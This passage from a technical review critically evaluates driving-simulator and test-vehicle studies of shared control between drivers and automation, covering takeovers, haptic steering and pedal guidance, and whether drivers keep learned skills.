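Constant settings are particularly doubtful just after a driver takes over from automation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, built a simulated driver with three human limits: it misjudges distances, reacts especially strongly to fast-approaching objects, and acts after a delay. A computer keeps adjusting these limits to fit a real person's steering and pedal use as they drive. In a test with 41 people, the adjusted model predicted more of the dangerous takeovers than models with constant settings did, and predicted them earlier. Drivers who have been steering all along may change less abruptly, but a sudden hazard could affect them similarly.

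Better driver models will make simulations more realistic, but researchers still have to measure how people respond to a particular system before they can simulate those responses. Simulation is most useful for testing a mechanism, such as whether slowing down early leaves enough room to stop, and for repeating a scene at many speeds and distances. It can also rule out a bad design with little effort, as the aggressive version on the motorway shows.

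Small differences in the driver's response can matter a great deal. In the pedestrian example, a car at 28.5 km/h just stops within 8 m, given a half-second delay before full braking at 0.8 g. If the driver sees no reason to slow down and stays at 33 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h with the same delay and braking.

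## Simulator experiments on emergency takeovers

In a driving simulator, real people respond to the assistance, so simulators are especially useful for studying takeovers, where someone who has been letting the car drive must suddenly act. Zhou and colleagues tested their replayed expert drive in such a takeover, and this experiment comes closest to testing the claim in their introduction.

### A takeover with no time to prepare

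Thirty-two people each completed five drives in a desktop simulator, with two takeover requests per drive. After a request, the driver either got full control or shared it equally with a recording of one experienced driver's driving.

The car in front braked at 9.8 m/s², about as hard as a car can on a dry road. In one condition it started braking a second after the takeover request, and in the more urgent one it started at the same moment.

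Other researchers give drivers much more notice. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request comes when the car is 7 s away from a collision scene ahead. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) allows about 4 to 7 s. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 100 m in 7 s, which leaves the driver time to look up, check the next lane and steer around the obstacle. The drivers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had almost no time for any of this. Shared control should be most useful when there is so little notice, because the system can act while the driver is still working out what is happening. But Zhou and colleagues' results may not apply to takeovers with more notice.

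The minimum time to collision (TTC) was significantly higher with shared control than with a full handover in both conditions (p = 0.024 and p = 0.044). If these p-values come from paired t-tests, the average gain was modest, at about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the drivers' individual changes.

TET and TIT, which both account for how long danger lasts, did not change significantly. The drivers stayed further from a crash at the worst moment, but there is no clear evidence that they spent less time in danger. TIT also reflects severity, so it should have fallen if the worst moment had become much milder and the danger had lasted equally long. The improvement was therefore probably small or brief.

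Three measures in two conditions make six comparisons, and a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. Neither result meets this threshold.

### Gains and losses for individual drivers

The results for individual drivers are more convincing. In the urgent condition, sharing raised the minimum TTC by more than 0.2 s for 26 of the 32 drivers. The minimum TTC changed little for five drivers and fell for one. If sharing had no effect and each of the 27 drivers with a clear change was equally likely to gain or lose, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million experiments. Practice could still explain the gains if the shared drives tended to come later.

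Results this consistent in direction would usually give a much smaller p-value for the average. The gains may have varied greatly in size, the one loss may have been very large, or the test may not have compared each driver with themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also report that several drivers crashed under shared control in the urgent condition. A crash means a minimum TTC of zero, so a driver whose minimum rose by more than 0.2 s under shared control cannot have crashed there. If each driver has one value per condition, the crashes must be among the other six drivers. Five of those six had about the same minimum under both strategies, so any of them who crashed under shared control also crashed, or came within a fraction of a second of crashing, after a full handover. On this reading, shared control mostly did not help drivers who were in trouble under either strategy, and it can have made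 the outcome clearly worse for only one driver.

But if the values are averages over several takeovers, a driver could crash once under shared control and still show an overall gain. Crash counts for each strategy would be more informative than the number of drivers whose average improved.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences between drivers to workload. They suggest that sharing control overloaded some people, who then drove less safely, and they recommend training to prevent this. However, the group that did worse consists of one driver, so its average workload is one person's answers to a questionnaire. That person may have had a bad day, or disliked the system for reasons unrelated to mental load. Driving less safely could also have raised the workload rating, because a driver who has just had a frightening near-miss is likely to rate the drive as demanding. Comparing the change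 in workload with the change in minimum TTC across all 32 drivers would be a better test.

The drivers were also young and fairly inexperienced. Their average driving experience was 3.4 years according to the text, but the three group averages imply about 4.5. Such samples are common in this field. For example, the 41 people whose takeovers Sun and colleagues recorded had an average age of 23. Dai and colleagues found that experienced drivers control the car better after a takeover, so they may gain less from an expert's help than Zhou and colleagues' drivers did. They may also be more likely to resist it. The results are even less informative about elderly drivers, for whom Inoue and colleagues designed their system.

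The most important missing condition is one in which drivers share control with a system that has no expert model. Zhou and colleagues could have given an ordinary adaptive cruise control the same half share of the pedals. Unlike the replayed expert recording, it would have measured the distance to the car in front and braked for it, and it might well have performed better. Without this comparison, the experiment supports sharing control over handing it over at once, but it cannot show that expert shared control is better than other kinds.

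### Why drivers brake later with assistance

In Zhou and colleagues' study, drivers generally braked later with shared control than after a full handover, yet their minimum time to collision (TTC) was higher. Since quicker reactions cannot explain this extra margin, it probably came from the system's braking.

The stopping distance under shared control depends heavily on that braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s² 1 s after a full handover, the car stops in 25.9 m. Now suppose that under shared control the driver brakes 0.2 s later and the blend halves the effect of the pedal. If the system contributes 2 m/s² of braking from the start, the car stops in 26.2 m, so the early braking almost makes up for the delay and the weaker pedal. The car stops in 22.1 m if the system contributes 3 m/s², and in 40.8 m if it contributes nothing.

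The higher minimum TTC therefore suggests that the expert's recording included useful braking near the place where the lead car stopped. Shared control may also have left the drivers further behind the lead car before it braked. If the recording did include the right braking, the test favoured a replay model, because the hazard appeared where the recorded braking was suitable.

Later braking does not necessarily mean worse driving. A driver may brake later because they see that the car is already slowing down, or because they expect the car to deal with the problem. Reaction time would be the same in both cases, and the difference would become clear only when the system failed to brake. Researchers could test for this by turning off the system's braking in one event without telling the drivers.

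The desktop simulator makes the delay harder to interpret. Drivers feel it at once when a real car brakes hard, but at a desk they have to notice on a screen that the car is slowing down. In a real car, they might therefore realise sooner that the system is helping, and either join in or leave it to the system.

Trust probably affects which of these a driver does. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Effects of trust in human-automation shared control*, using a simulator and 24 drivers. Four of the researchers had also worked on the takeover experiment. The drivers again used an expert shared control system, which assisted with both speed and steering. They rated their trust in its safety, its efficiency and how easy it made the car to control. All three ratings were more strongly related to where the drivers looked than to anything else they did.

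Drivers who looked away from the road for longer had a lower minimum TTC, and this effect was stronger among those who trusted the system more. In a simple form, the relationship is

minimum TTC = a − bE − cET,

where E is the time with eyes off the road, T is the trust rating, and a, b and c are constants. The last term makes looking away more costly for trusting drivers. With invented values of b = 0.1 and c = 0.05, each extra second of looking away would lower the minimum by 0.15 s for a driver with a trust rating of 1, and by 0.35 s for a driver with a rating of 5.

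Yin and colleagues conclude that too much trust leads to unsafe behaviour, especially poor monitoring. This is plausible and fits Wang and colleagues' observation that people who depend too much on automation take a long time to resume control in critical situations. But Yin and colleagues measured trust and did not vary it, so careless drivers may both trust the system more and pay less attention to the road. The sample of 24 people is also small for this kind of analysis. Even a simple correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and an effect that depends on two variables at once is harder to detect.

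Drivers who found the car easier to control also had slightly less conflict with the system in their average braking. Low conflict can mean that the driver and the system cooperate well, or that the driver leaves the braking to the system, so it is reassuring only if the system brakes correctly.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory at Tongji University in Shanghai, later built trust into the control rule. Their method, described in *Human-machine Cooperative Control Strategy Considering Human-machine Trust Matching*, estimates how far the driver and the machine trust each other and divides control authority according to how well the two levels match. In tests with drivers, path tracking became 70.91% more accurate on average and the drivers' burden fell by 44.03%. These are large gains in control efficiency, but neither figure measures safety, because a driver who trusts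 the system too much could have a light burden and follow the path accurately until something unexpected happened.

### What happens when the steering fails silently

Shared steering does not seem to slow drivers down in the same way. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared haptic guidance with a form of traded control, in which the automation stopped steering whenever the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque. The 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets and drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way road, overtaking slower vehicles. Each participant completed four drives with each system. Once in every drive with automation, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them.

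Drivers reacted much faster to the failure with haptic guidance than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations. However, the researchers measured reactions differently for the two systems: with guidance, a reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the motor's, and with traded control, when the driver took over authority. Drivers with guidance were already steering, so one who merely held the wheel still against the motor could count as having reacted before noticing the motorcyclist.

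The minimum TTC is a fairer comparison because the researchers calculated it the same way for both systems. It was about a third of a standard deviation higher with haptic guidance (p = 0.03), but this was one of eight planned comparisons, so it is only moderate evidence. The drivers also knew the automation might fail, and after the first few drives they could expect it to. Someone who has driven for months without a failure would probably be less ready to take over.

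Haptic guidance had mixed effects on control efficiency. It reduced the maximum torque drivers had to apply by 0.57 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how often they reversed the steering, how smoothly the car moved or how much they fought the system.

This system had no expert driver model. It followed a recorded path, and to test the driver, the researchers chose paths that led to the motorcyclist. The experiment shows that a driver with their hands on the wheel is better able to correct the automation, which also applies when an expert model is wrong. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the wider choice between sharing control and taking turns as a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

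### Overtaking against oncoming traffic

A system can also share control by making a dangerous manoeuvre harder to carry out. In *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022), Marcano, Tango and colleagues had 13 drivers follow a lorry at 70 km/h on a two-way road and overtake it repeatedly. Sometimes the road was clear, and sometimes an oncoming vehicle appeared too close for them to finish overtaking.

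One system combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control, as in many cars on sale. It switched its steering off when the driver applied more than 3 newton metres of torque, and gave no help after that. The shared system let the driver pull out freely only if it could see far enough ahead and there was enough time. Otherwise it steered back towards the lane, with more torque as the oncoming vehicle got closer.

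With shared control, about 97% of overtaking attempts kept a time to collision (TTC) of at least 1.5 s, roughly 20 percentage points more than with the conventional system. There was one near-miss (a TTC below 0.5 s) with shared control and seven with the conventional system. Each system had one crash, and one driver using the conventional system also skidded off the road.

The reduction in near-misses could be due to chance. If both systems were equally likely to produce near-misses, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. The drop in events with a TTC between 0.5 and 1.5 s, from almost 20% of attempts to around 2%, is better evidence. But a few drivers may account for many of these events, and Marcano and colleagues give no significance tests for the safety results.

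The crash under shared control happened as the driver moved back into the lane after passing the lorry, because the driver had not kept up enough speed. The system shared only the steering, so it could not accelerate to complete the manoeuvre. An expert model that covered both the steering and the pedals might have helped, provided its recordings included overtaking with little room to spare.

The two systems differed in more than shared control. The shared system displayed a message suggesting when to overtake, changed over more gradually, and switched itself back on after the manoeuvre. The driver had to press a button to reactivate the conventional system, and Marcano and colleagues attribute that system's six lane departures on returning from an overtake to this button. Automatic reactivation might therefore have prevented those departures, even without shared control during the overtake.

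The human expert knowledge that Marcano and colleagues describe in their system consists of rules that engineers wrote, such as giving the system more authority when the car is leaving its lane and an oncoming vehicle is close. The system is not expert shared control, because the engineers did not derive these rules from recordings of skilled drivers.

### When the driver gets in the way

Both of these experiments compared shared control with systems that left the driver to steer alone at the critical moment. Shared control compares less favorably with a system that needs no help from the driver. *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* (Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 24 drivers at 90 km/h on a two-way road. A motorcyclist hidden behind an oncoming car suddenly pulled into the driver's lane to overtake. When the system predicted a collision, it switched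 its target path to the right-hand edge of the lane.

The motor's torque was limited to 3, 6 or 12 newton metres. The drivers either watched the road or solved puzzles on a touchscreen with one hand on the wheel. Sarabia and colleagues also ran the system once at each torque limit with nobody holding the wheel. A pass counted as a near-miss if it left less than 20 cm of clearance.

| Torque limit | Driver | Motorcyclists | Crashes | Near-misses | Off the road | Safe |
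|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nm | Attentive | 102 | 22 | 27 | 6 | 47 (46%) |
| 3 Nm | Distracted | 110 | 89 | 20 | 0 | 1 (1%) |
| 3 Nm | None | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Nm | Attentive | 104 | 16 | 18 | 4 | 66 (63%) |
| 6 Nm | Distracted | 115 | 34 | 42 | 4 | 35 (30%) |
| 6 Nm | None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 Nm | Attentive | 105 | 7 | 17 | 5 | 76 (72%) |
| 12 Nm | Distracted | 115 | 20 | 33 | 3 | 59 (51%) |
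| 12 Nm | None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

(The published table lists 12 crashes for attentive drivers at the lowest level, but both the row and the column totals require 22.)

When the system drove alone, it never crashed, even at 3 newton metres of torque. When a distracted driver was holding the wheel, four out of five encounters at the same torque ended in a crash. Distracted drivers were not looking at the road, so they could not have chosen to steer towards the motorcyclist. The weight and stiffness of the driver's arm probably kept the motor from turning the wheel quickly enough.

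Attentive drivers did better than distracted ones at every level of assistance. With the weakest assistance, they achieved a longer time to collision than the system did alone, because their steering supplemented a motor too weak to keep a safe distance. At 6 and 12 newton metres, the motor was strong enough, and the average driver made the result worse. Drivers therefore improve on automation that is weak or wrong, as in the silent failures, but can interfere when it is strong and correct.

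The lowest torque limit in this experiment was almost useless with distracted drivers, and the guidance torques used by Inoue and by Chen and colleagues are generally even lower. This is a problem for haptic systems based on an expert model, although those systems are meant to act earlier, when less force is enough.

The 12 newton metre level had the fewest crashes, but drivers rated it as too strong and were least satisfied with it. They preferred 6 newton metres. Sarabia and colleagues suggest steer-by-wire, in which the steering wheel has no mechanical link to the front wheels, so the car could swerve without pulling the wheel out of the driver's hands. This would also prevent a driver's stiff arms from blocking the manoeuvre, but it would remove the direct resistance that helped drivers correct the silent failures.

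Sarabia and colleagues also claim a large improvement over driving without assistance, but they compare whole runs with individual encounters. No driver completed an entire unassisted run safely, and the researchers left these runs out of their statistical analysis. For assisted drivers, they used the share of individual motorcyclists avoided. If the chance of avoiding each motorcyclist was 72%, the best figure for assisted drivers, and the encounters were independent, only about 20% of runs with five motorcyclists would be entirely safe. At the 46% that attentive drivers achieved with the weakest assistance, the figure would be about 2%. Assistance probably helped, but unassisted drivers may still have avoided some motorcyclists in the runs they failed.

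### Comparing the experiments

Ranking these systems by their TTC results would be misleading, because Zhou and colleagues measured TTC to a car in front and the overtaking experiment measured it to an oncoming vehicle. A TTC of 1.5 s means a gap of about 67 m between cars approaching each other at 90 and 70 km/h, but 7.5 m when a driver is closing on the car ahead at 5 m/s. A driver behind a slower car can remove the danger by braking to its speed, but a driver facing oncoming traffic also has to get out of the lane. Sarabia and colleagues used a third method, which predicts the movement of both vehicles as rectangles over the next two seconds. Their definition of a safe encounter depends on distance, so their 72% and the 97% from the overtaking experiment do not measure the same thing.

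In three experiments, drivers kept a larger safety margin when they shared control with the automation than when it left them to act alone. Two of the three systems tested had no expert driver model. The gain Zhou and colleagues found over a full handover is therefore about what one would expect from shared control in general, even without the expert recording.

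## Simulator experiments on steering and speed guidance

In an emergency takeover, the driver may have about a second to act. An expert model should be more useful earlier, while there is still time to choose a better path or a lower speed. Several groups have tested this kind of guidance in simulators, and some then switched it off to see what the drivers had learned.

### Steering guidance for elderly drivers

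In 2017, Inoue and colleagues tested their system with eight drivers, average age 68, who changed lanes at about 60 km/h (16.6 m/s). A motor guided the steering wheel towards the expert model's angle, either alone or together with yaw-moment control through the rear wheels.

Adding yaw-moment control helped six of the eight drivers, while one followed the path worse. This is only weak evidence because, with so few drivers, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight if yaw-moment control had no effect and seven drivers changed at random. The thesis by Inoue (2017) also reports that drivers steered more smoothly and the car came closer to the expert model's path with the guidance torque, and that both effects were stronger with yaw-moment control.

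Yaw-moment control probably helps elderly drivers by reducing the effort needed to turn the wheel. If the car moves 3.5 m sideways in 4 s, accelerating smoothly to one side and then the other, its sideways acceleration peaks at about 1.4 m/s². By Inoue's calculations for 60 km/h, this takes 1.8 newton metres at the steering wheel without the control and 1.5 with it. The same effect could explain the driver who did worse, because it also amplifies steering mistakes.

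These are gains in control efficiency, and the path error is a lenient measure because it is the deviation from the expert model's own path. Smoother steering in a lane change may well make a collision less likely, but to show this, researchers would need to add another vehicle and measure how close the drivers came to it.

Even so, the experiment is valuable because it tested people the system is meant for. In the other experiments with novices and learners described below, the average age was about 23.

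### Guidance on bends

Just before their claim, Zhou and colleagues cite the FAST-zero 2019 paper on curved paths, which comes from the same line of research. In *Shared Control of Steering with Longitudinal Control Assistance in Curved Path Tracking*, Aikawa, Raksincharoensak and Inoue (2017) had already built an expert driver model for the same task, also with elderly drivers in mind.

Aikawa and colleagues argue that earlier shared-steering systems neglected speed, whereas an expert combines steering and speed control. Their model generates a reference curvature step by step and uses it to calculate both steering and speed control. Combining the two makes sense because sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/R, where v is speed and R is the bend's radius. In a bend with a 50 m radius, it is 5.6 m/s² at 60 km/h but only 2.5 m/s² at 40 km/h. If a driver enters too fast, steering guidance cannot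 reduce this acceleration without letting the car run wide.

The researchers evaluated the model by comparing it with one real expert's driving on curved paths. A close match would show that the model resembles this expert, but not that it helps other drivers. The task also involved no high-risk interaction, and judging by its title, neither did the 2019 study.

Separating steering from speed can also cause a problem if drivers respond to better steering by going faster. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, 2016) investigated this possibility in a simulator. Steering guidance makes it easier to keep to the lane, but drivers sometimes adapt to assistance in ways that reduce its safety benefit. A 10% increase in speed lengthens the braking distance by 21%, even if the car follows its path more closely.

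Many experiments cannot detect this kind of adaptation because the drivers do not choose their speed. In the next experiment, the novices were told to drive at 60 km/h, and in the racing experiment described below, a computer controlled the speed. Drivers in both could therefore steer better but could not respond by driving faster.

### An expert model against a conventional controller

Lee and colleagues compared their expert model with a conventional controller that differed only in the source of its target angle. Both used the same steering motor and the same rule for setting its torque.

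The conventional controller looks at a point one second ahead on the centre of the lane. It calculates the target steering angle as

θ = 7.65 · e_p + 1.00 · e_d,

where e_p is the angle in degrees between the car's heading and that point, and e_d is the car's sideways distance from the centre in metres. If the point is 2° to the left and the car is half a metre too far to the right, the target is about 16° to the left. Nobody has to record a skilled driver to obtain this angle.

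Eighteen men aged 18 to 28, with no licence or very little driving experience, took part. Each drove a winding 4 km course three times, once with each kind of guidance and once without any. The researchers balanced the order across the group.

| Measure | Expert model compared with no guidance | Conventional controller compared with no guidance | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading error | Better | Better | Conventional |
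| Distance from lane centre | No clear difference | Worse | No clear difference |
| Share of time less than 1 s from crossing a lane line | Better | Better | Conventional |
| Steering reversals of more than 1° | Better | Better | Expert |
| Steering reversals of more than 4° | Better | Better | Conventional |
| Steering reversals of more than 8° | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Speed error | No clear difference | Better | No clear difference |
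| Abruptness of accelerator movements | Worse | Worse | No clear difference |
| Accelerator reversals of more than 0.25° | Worse | No clear difference | No clear difference |

("No clear difference" means that the difference was not statistically significant.)

The third row, the time that novices spent about to leave their lane, is the closest to a safety measure. Both kinds of guidance reduced this time, but the conventional controller, which uses a simple formula, reduced it more. The expert model did what it was supposed to do, since it reduced the time to about what the experienced drivers had achieved on their own in an earlier test. But a model that imitates people will usually be about as good as those people at best, a limit that doesn't apply to a formula.

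The earlier test also helps explain why the expert model did not bring novices closer to the lane centre. On a similar 4 km course without guidance, the experienced drivers had smaller heading errors than the novices, made fewer large steering reversals and spent less time close to leaving the lane. But they did not keep significantly closer to the target speed or the lane centre, so a model built from their driving was unlikely to improve novices' lane centring.

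The expert model did better than the conventional controller on small steering reversals, which suggests smoother steering. It was also the only guidance that drivers rated as significantly more comfortable than driving without guidance, although the difference in comfort between the two kinds of guidance was not significant. These results partly support the claim that an expert model improves control efficiency, but the evidence is mixed because the conventional controller led to fewer medium-sized reversals.

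The guidance was also very strong. Its main term was 0.6 newton metres per degree, more than eight times the value in Inoue's experiment on parked vehicles. The results may therefore reflect how well each controller drives more than how well a person works with it. With weaker guidance, drivers would have more influence, and a human-like target might have more of an advantage.

This experiment is the most direct evidence on whether an expert model is better than other guidance, and the conventional controller mostly did better at lane keeping. The course had no traffic or obstacles, so the ranking might differ near a hazard, although neither controller takes other road users into account.

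### Guidance through the accelerator pedal

The same experiment tested guidance through the accelerator pedal. When the driver pressed the pedal further than the expert model would, it pushed back, as if it had reached the end of its travel. The conventional version did nothing until the car reached 66 km/h, 10% above the target, and then pushed the foot up as a warning.

With both versions, novices' pedal movements were more abrupt and further from the expert model's output than without guidance. The expert version also caused more small reversals. However, the conventional version kept the speed closer to the target, probably because a warning that appears only above a fixed speed is easy to understand.

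The drivers did not notice that their pedal use had become worse. They rated both kinds of pedal guidance as significantly more effective than no guidance, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading. The paper's discussion mentions low effectiveness scores, but its results show the opposite.

Lee and colleagues suggest three explanations. Haptic guidance may suit large movements better than fine adjustments. Novices may be too busy to interpret forces on their hands and foot at the same time. Finally, the model predicts only 0.2 s ahead, which may be too short for the foot because the foot is slower and less precise than the hand.

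If the first explanation is right, speed guidance may still work near hazards. Holding 60 km/h on an open road takes many tiny corrections, but slowing for a parked van takes one large movement, lifting the foot. A driver might understand a pedal that pushes back beside a van much more easily than one that pushes back slightly every few seconds.

However, a pedal that only pushes the foot up cannot brake. Suppose releasing the accelerator slows the car at 1 m/s². To slow from 40 to 26 km/h by the time the car reaches the van, the driver has to release it about 36 m before the van. If the system detects the van later, or the driver resists the pedal, the car will pass too fast unless the driver or the system also brakes.

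### Passing a parked car

Chen and colleagues tested a system that brakes only when the driver leaves the safe range. Twenty-six people with Japanese driving licences used it in a simulator to pass a parked vehicle on a residential street.

All participants completed five stages in the same order: free driving, weak assistance, free driving, strong assistance, and free driving again. Strong assistance used a narrower safe range, so the system intervened sooner. Each stage had two practice drives followed by three test drives. The researchers recorded the sideways distance to the parked vehicle and the speed while passing it.

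| Stage | Change in margin | Change in passing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak assistance | +6.4% | −33.5% |
| Assistance off | +3.2% | −10.3% |
| Strong assistance | +14.0% | −51.2% |
| Assistance off again | +9.7% | −22.3% |

(All changes are averages relative to the first stage.)

The lower speed improves safety more than the larger margin does. If a driver originally passes at 30 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5.9 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop. At a speed 51.2% lower, it needs 3.4 m, and at a speed 22.3% lower, 6.8 m. If the original margin was 1 m, a 14% increase adds only 14 cm, which gives slightly more room if a car door opens but makes little difference if a child runs into the road.

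The halved speed shows how much the system's limited braking can do if it starts early enough. This result, obtained with human drivers, supports the same mechanism as the darting-pedestrian simulation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the system improved drivers' "inherent characteristic", because about 44% of the speed reduction under strong assistance and about 69% of the increase in margin remained with the assistance off. This effect on the drivers themselves is harder to interpret because no control group drove the same number of times without assistance.

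By the start of the last stage, each person had driven the task 20 times. Practice alone might have made them pass the parked vehicle more smoothly or leave more room. It seems less likely to have made them slow down, since people usually become more confident on a familiar road, so the lower speed is probably at least partly an effect of the assistance. However, the participants had also learned what the researchers wanted, because the car had repeatedly braked beside the same parked vehicle. A cooperative participant may slow down there for the rest of the session but drive as usual afterward.

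Because the order was fixed, it is also impossible to tell whether the larger change in the last stage came from the stronger assistance or from more drives with assistance. A better experiment would give different groups weak, strong or no assistance, then test all of them a week later on a street with a different kind of blind spot.

Participants' acceptance ratings, given from 0 to 5 for aspects such as satisfaction, are also unclear. The paper reports that weak assistance scored lower than strong assistance, but then concludes that stronger assistance may reduce acceptance. If a higher score means greater acceptance, these statements contradict each other. The experiment therefore provides no reliable evidence that drivers disliked the stronger version.

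The safe limits in this experiment came from an assumed formula, so the results show that early guidance can make people pass a parked vehicle more slowly even without an expert driver model. Limits taken from instructors might balance caution and delay better, but the experiment did not test this.

### Whether drivers keep the skill

Guidance can improve driving by correcting mistakes while the system is on or by teaching the driver not to make them. These two aims can conflict, because a driver who never has to correct an error may not learn how. Chen and colleagues cite a report by Heijer and others that drivers keep the improvement even if the assistance fails, while *Cyber Racing Coach* cites work by de Winter and colleagues in warning that constant assistance may weaken skills.

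To measure what people learn from assistance, researchers have to test them without it after training. *Human-like Haptic Assistance* (Lee, 2019) describes two such experiments. The first began with guidance and, as learners improved, gradually replaced it with disturbance, a force that makes the steering task harder. The method showed some advantages, but none of the later tests showed a significant difference.

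The second experiment compared guidance from the neural-network model of experienced drivers with conventional guidance. This time, both kinds of guidance weakened as the learner's performance improved. Learners drove 20 training runs and took tests before training, immediately afterwards and after a delay. Overall, their steering became more accurate and more stable with the expert model than with conventional guidance.

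This is a reversal, because the conventional controller had been better in most respects while it was helping novices. Lee attributes the result to the model's human-like steering. A learner may find it easier to adopt a person's movements than corrections calculated from a formula. The novices in the earlier experiment also rated conventional steering guidance as significantly less helpful for improving their skill than driving with no guidance.

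If the result holds up, teaching drivers may be the strongest case for using an expert model. The result is also one of the few in which an expert model did better than another form of guidance. But the skill was steering accurately and steadily along a road, and a driver can master this and still fail to slow down for a parked van.

*Cyber Racing Coach* shows dependence on assistance more clearly. Its 48 participants steered a simulated race car around a copy of the Thunderhill West circuit in California, while a computer controlled the speed, up to 27.5 m/s (99 km/h). They first drove eight laps without assistance, then completed 25 training runs, took a ten-minute break and drove another eight runs without assistance. One group trained without assistance, another with full assistance throughout, and a third with assistance that faded.

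The system gave each run a score from 0 to 100, mainly for lap time but also for staying on the track. In the fading group, this score determined how much help the driver got next. A score of 95 reduced the assistance by 7.5 points out of 100, and a score of 70 raised it by 16. The program then combined this result with a planned curve and kept it within limits. At run 12, the assistance could range from 35 to 71, but by run 20 it could not exceed 13, even for a struggling driver. The last two training runs had no assistance.

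| Training | Average score before | Average score after | Gain | Area driven outside the track after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 43.5 | 68.0 | 24.6 | 64 m² |
| Full assistance | 39.2 | 63.4 | 24.2 | 111 m² |
| Fading assistance | 49.6 | 86.8 | 37.2 | 19 m² |

The group with full assistance learned no more than the group that trained alone. The fully assisted drivers averaged about 95 by the end of training but only 63 without assistance, so their good performance during training came almost entirely from the system. The group with fading assistance scored about 85 through most of training and 87 afterwards, so its members could drive about as well alone as they had with help.

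The fading group had a significantly better final score and lap time than both other groups. It also completed all its test runs, whereas the others still lost control occasionally. It left the track significantly less than the full-assistance group, but its difference from the group that trained alone fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Completing a lap without spinning off is one kind of safety, but the experiment included no other cars and so did not test collision avoidance between vehicles.

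The final scores somewhat exaggerate the advantage of fading because the fading group was already 6 to 10 points ahead before training, although this difference was not statistically significant. The gains in the table, which account for this earlier lead, were about 13 points larger with fading than with either alternative, while the final scores differed by 19 to 23 points.

With full assistance, the motor steered the car and cancelled the driver's own torque, so in principle the driver had no influence on the wheel. This is closer to holding the wheel of a self-driving car than to shared control. When the assistance ended, these drivers also had to get used to ordinary tyre forces, which the system had hidden throughout their training. The researchers suggest that this confused them and made them turn late.

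The experiment therefore does not show that all constant guidance prevents learning. With a weaker motor, drivers would still make part of each movement themselves. The experiment also does not test an expert driver model, because the steering came from a controller that calculated the fastest safe path. But the fading method would work with any reference, and Lee's second experiment suggests that a human reference could be a good choice.

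Ten minutes is also a short time to remember a skill. Most participants were of student age, and 37 of the 48 had driven a race car or go-kart before, so they may have learned faster than most people would. The researchers suggest using the method to teach drivers to avoid imminent collisions but have not tested this.

Fading out the assistance may not be the right goal for the elderly drivers in Inoue and colleagues' work. Training cannot fully reverse a decline in eyesight or reaction time, so those drivers would probably need the assistance every day. Dependence would then matter mainly when a sensor failed or they borrowed a car without the system. To measure that risk, researchers would have to let people drive with the system for months and then observe how they pass a parked van without it.

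## Tests in real vehicles and evidence from the road

A mistake in a real car can injure the driver, so vehicle tests of shared control are much smaller than the simulator experiments. They are still useful because the driver feels the car brake and turn, and because the motors and computers have to work in real time.

### Prototypes

Chen and colleagues installed the system from their parked-vehicle simulator experiment in a small electric car. One person, who had driven intelligent vehicles before but did not know the purpose of the research, drove it at low speed past a parked vehicle on a road 7 m wide. Motors on the steering shaft and brake pedal provided the assistance. The researchers assumed the system already had the obstacle's position, so they tested control but not sensing. They tried three combinations of limits.

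| Test | Room required beside the parked vehicle | Speed limit | Steering assistance | Braking assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | More | Lower | Yes | Yes |
| B | Less | Lower | None | Yes |
| C | Less | Higher | Yes, stronger and later than in A | None |

In test C, the car arrived faster because the system did not brake. The car went slightly outside the safe region despite the stronger steering assistance. This fits the simulator results, in which slowing down improved safety more than the extra room did. But one driver's runs cannot show how other drivers would respond, and Chen and colleagues write that their conditions were unsuitable for more critical manoeuvres at higher speed. As in the simulator, the safe limits did not come from expert recordings.

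The Japanese project on experienced drivers, which ran from 2010 and was due to end in 2019, built a car around an expert model. According to Raksincharoensak, the car had cameras, a laser scanner, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. The four experts behind the model were two driving instructors and two drivers who had received safety training at a carmaker for many years. In 2016 the team was using the car to test whether the model could plan a path and speed. Raksincharoensak's evidence for shared steering comes from a simulator, and the article lists further vehicle tests and research on driver acceptance as future work.

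Saito and colleagues ran a test on public roads in Tokyo in which the car braked towards the instructors' average speed. This is closer to expert shared control in ordinary use. One group received only warnings, so the effect of braking can be separated from that of a warning. The effect of the instructors' data cannot be isolated, because a car using the physics formula would have braked in nearly the same way.

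### Avoiding an obstacle at the last moment

*Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a more dangerous situation, using a full-size, 1,615 kg electric car on a closed road. The car was travelling at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) when the system detected an obstacle whose edge was 15 m ahead, or 1.2 s away. With the grip available on that road, a driver would have had to start braking fully within about 0.35 to 0.5 s to stop in time, so steering around the obstacle was more realistic.

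The system estimates how close the car is to a state from which no steering or braking could prevent a collision. For a state x, it calculates

V(x) = min over all possible controls of [max over time of h],

where h is positive if the car is touching the obstacle and negative if it is clear. A negative V means that some sequence of actions still avoids the crash. As V approaches zero, fewer escapes remain.

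The system also compares the driver's present action with the best available one. If the best action gives a value of −10 and the driver's gives −5, the driver scores 0.5. The system's share of control is then

α = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂),

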